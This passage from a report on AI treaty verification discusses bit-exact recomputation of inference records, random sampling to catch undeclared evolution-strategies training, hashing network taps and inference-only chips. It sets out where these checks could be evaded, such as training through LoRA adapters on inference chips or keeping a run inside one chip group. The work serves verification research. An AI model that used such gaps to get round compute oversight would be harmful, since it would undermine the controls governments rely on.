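Rounding makes this comparison harder. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips, software versions and batch sizes lead to different orders. Inspectors can accept any result within a set tolerance, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does for inference and fine-tuning. But the parties could still dispute whether a small mismatch comes from rounding or from changed weights.

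Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that inspectors often don't need a tolerance. Inference on Nvidia chips gave identical results every time if the chip type, weights, software, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The operator has to record these details, but only the batch size changes while the model runs. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

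Inspectors wouldn't need to check many records. If a share p of the records is false and they check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. Suppose a data centre declares 100 million answers as the work of an approved model, but 600,000 of them, the number in the earlier example, came from an ES run. Then 0.6% of the records are false, and 500 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This kind of sampling is relatively likely to catch ES because ES needs so many answers. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 records in a day would take about three server processors for the basic arithmetic, and at least ten times as many if the check also has to imitate the rounding.

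Cankaya tested the method only on Nvidia chips. The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design most frontier models use. Repeated runs of several such models on the same setup matched exactly, but Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results because of how its software converted compressed weights.

The work also covers only inference. Backward passes are harder to reproduce because some training software adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, though developers can choose software that doesn't. This limit matters less for forward-only training, which consists mostly of the forward passes that Cankaya's method can check. If a treaty allowed a declared ES run, inspectors should be able to rebuild any copy of the model from its seed, run it again and confirm its score. They could then repeat the update from the seeds and scores if the operator had also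 recorded how the program generated its random numbers. A declared ES run may therefore be easier to verify than a declared backpropagation run, although an undeclared ES run is harder to detect.

Recomputation works only if inspectors have a fixed register of permitted models, including any adapters. Otherwise, an operator could alter a model, declare its new weights and pass the check. Inspectors also need to know that the records are complete, because recomputation cannot detect undeclared work.

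### A system built around recomputation

Cankaya's system overview tries to meet the second condition with taps on the network cables that enter and leave each group of chips. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting country, so the data stays private. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the original data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, which recompute the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that could hash the traffic even though neither side trusts the other's electronics.

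The taps are useful against ES because they record the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Cankaya aims for recomputation to account for nearly everything that leaves a group of chips. The seeds and scores from an ES update would easily fit under a bandwidth cap, but they are not part of a declared chatbot's output, so they would need an explanation. A run that stayed within one group would send out less, and inspectors would have to rely on other parts of the design, including memory checks and a comparison of the chips' capacity with the declared work.

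The overview sets a goal of deploying the system within weeks or months, using mostly existing parts, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The design is still incomplete. Cankaya asks whether it is realistic to account for all outgoing traffic, since much of it has nothing to do with AI models. One main component is a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has yet built it in the form a treaty would need. The two countries would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was a violation or a technical fault.

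Reading the code is simpler, if inspectors have access to it. An ES program has to alter the weights, score the results and save a new model. Inspectors can find these steps if they look for them, but will miss them if they look only for a backward pass. Developers and governments may resist giving this access because the code is among their most valuable secrets.

### Inference-only chips

Another proposal is to replace general-purpose AI chips with ones that can run models but not train them. Several companies already sell chips designed for inference, but that doesn't prevent their use for training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post about training a model on Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, updated in 2026, adds that newer inference chips would probably be inefficient for pretraining but that a determined government might use them anyway. It concludes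 that chip designers would have to block training deliberately.

Blocking the backward pass would not stop ES. According to Sarkar and colleagues, EGGROLL can train any system that can run a batch of different LoRA adapters, if the results can be scored. Serving many customers' adapters at once is an ordinary use of an inference chip. A chip with no circuits for calculating gradients could therefore do most of the computation in an ES run, and another processor could calculate the update.

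What matters is whether the operator can change the weights that the chip uses:

| Chip design | Could ES change the model it runs? |
|---|---|
| Efficient at forward passes and poor at backward ones | Yes |
| Runs only approved programs, but accepts any weights | Yes |
| Accepts only approved weights, but any adapter | Yes, through the adapter |
| Accepts only approved weights and approved adapters | No |
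| Has its weights built into the circuits, but accepts any adapter | Yes, through the adapter |
| Has its weights built into the circuits and accepts no adapters | No |

A chip with permanently built-in weights and no adapters would offer the firmest guarantee against training, but its owner would have to replace it to use a newer model. Restricting chips to approved weights would be more flexible. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would run only code an international authority had certified for a particular model, such as code for inference on a 70-billion-weight Llama. A secure processor attached to each chip could enforce this, and the authority could add new models over time. To prevent training with evolution strategies (ES), the processor would have to check the weights and adapters as well as the code.

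In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop and that secure processors would take two to five years. Inspectors would have to rely on the other measures for general-purpose chips already in use until their owners replaced them or fitted them with secure processors.
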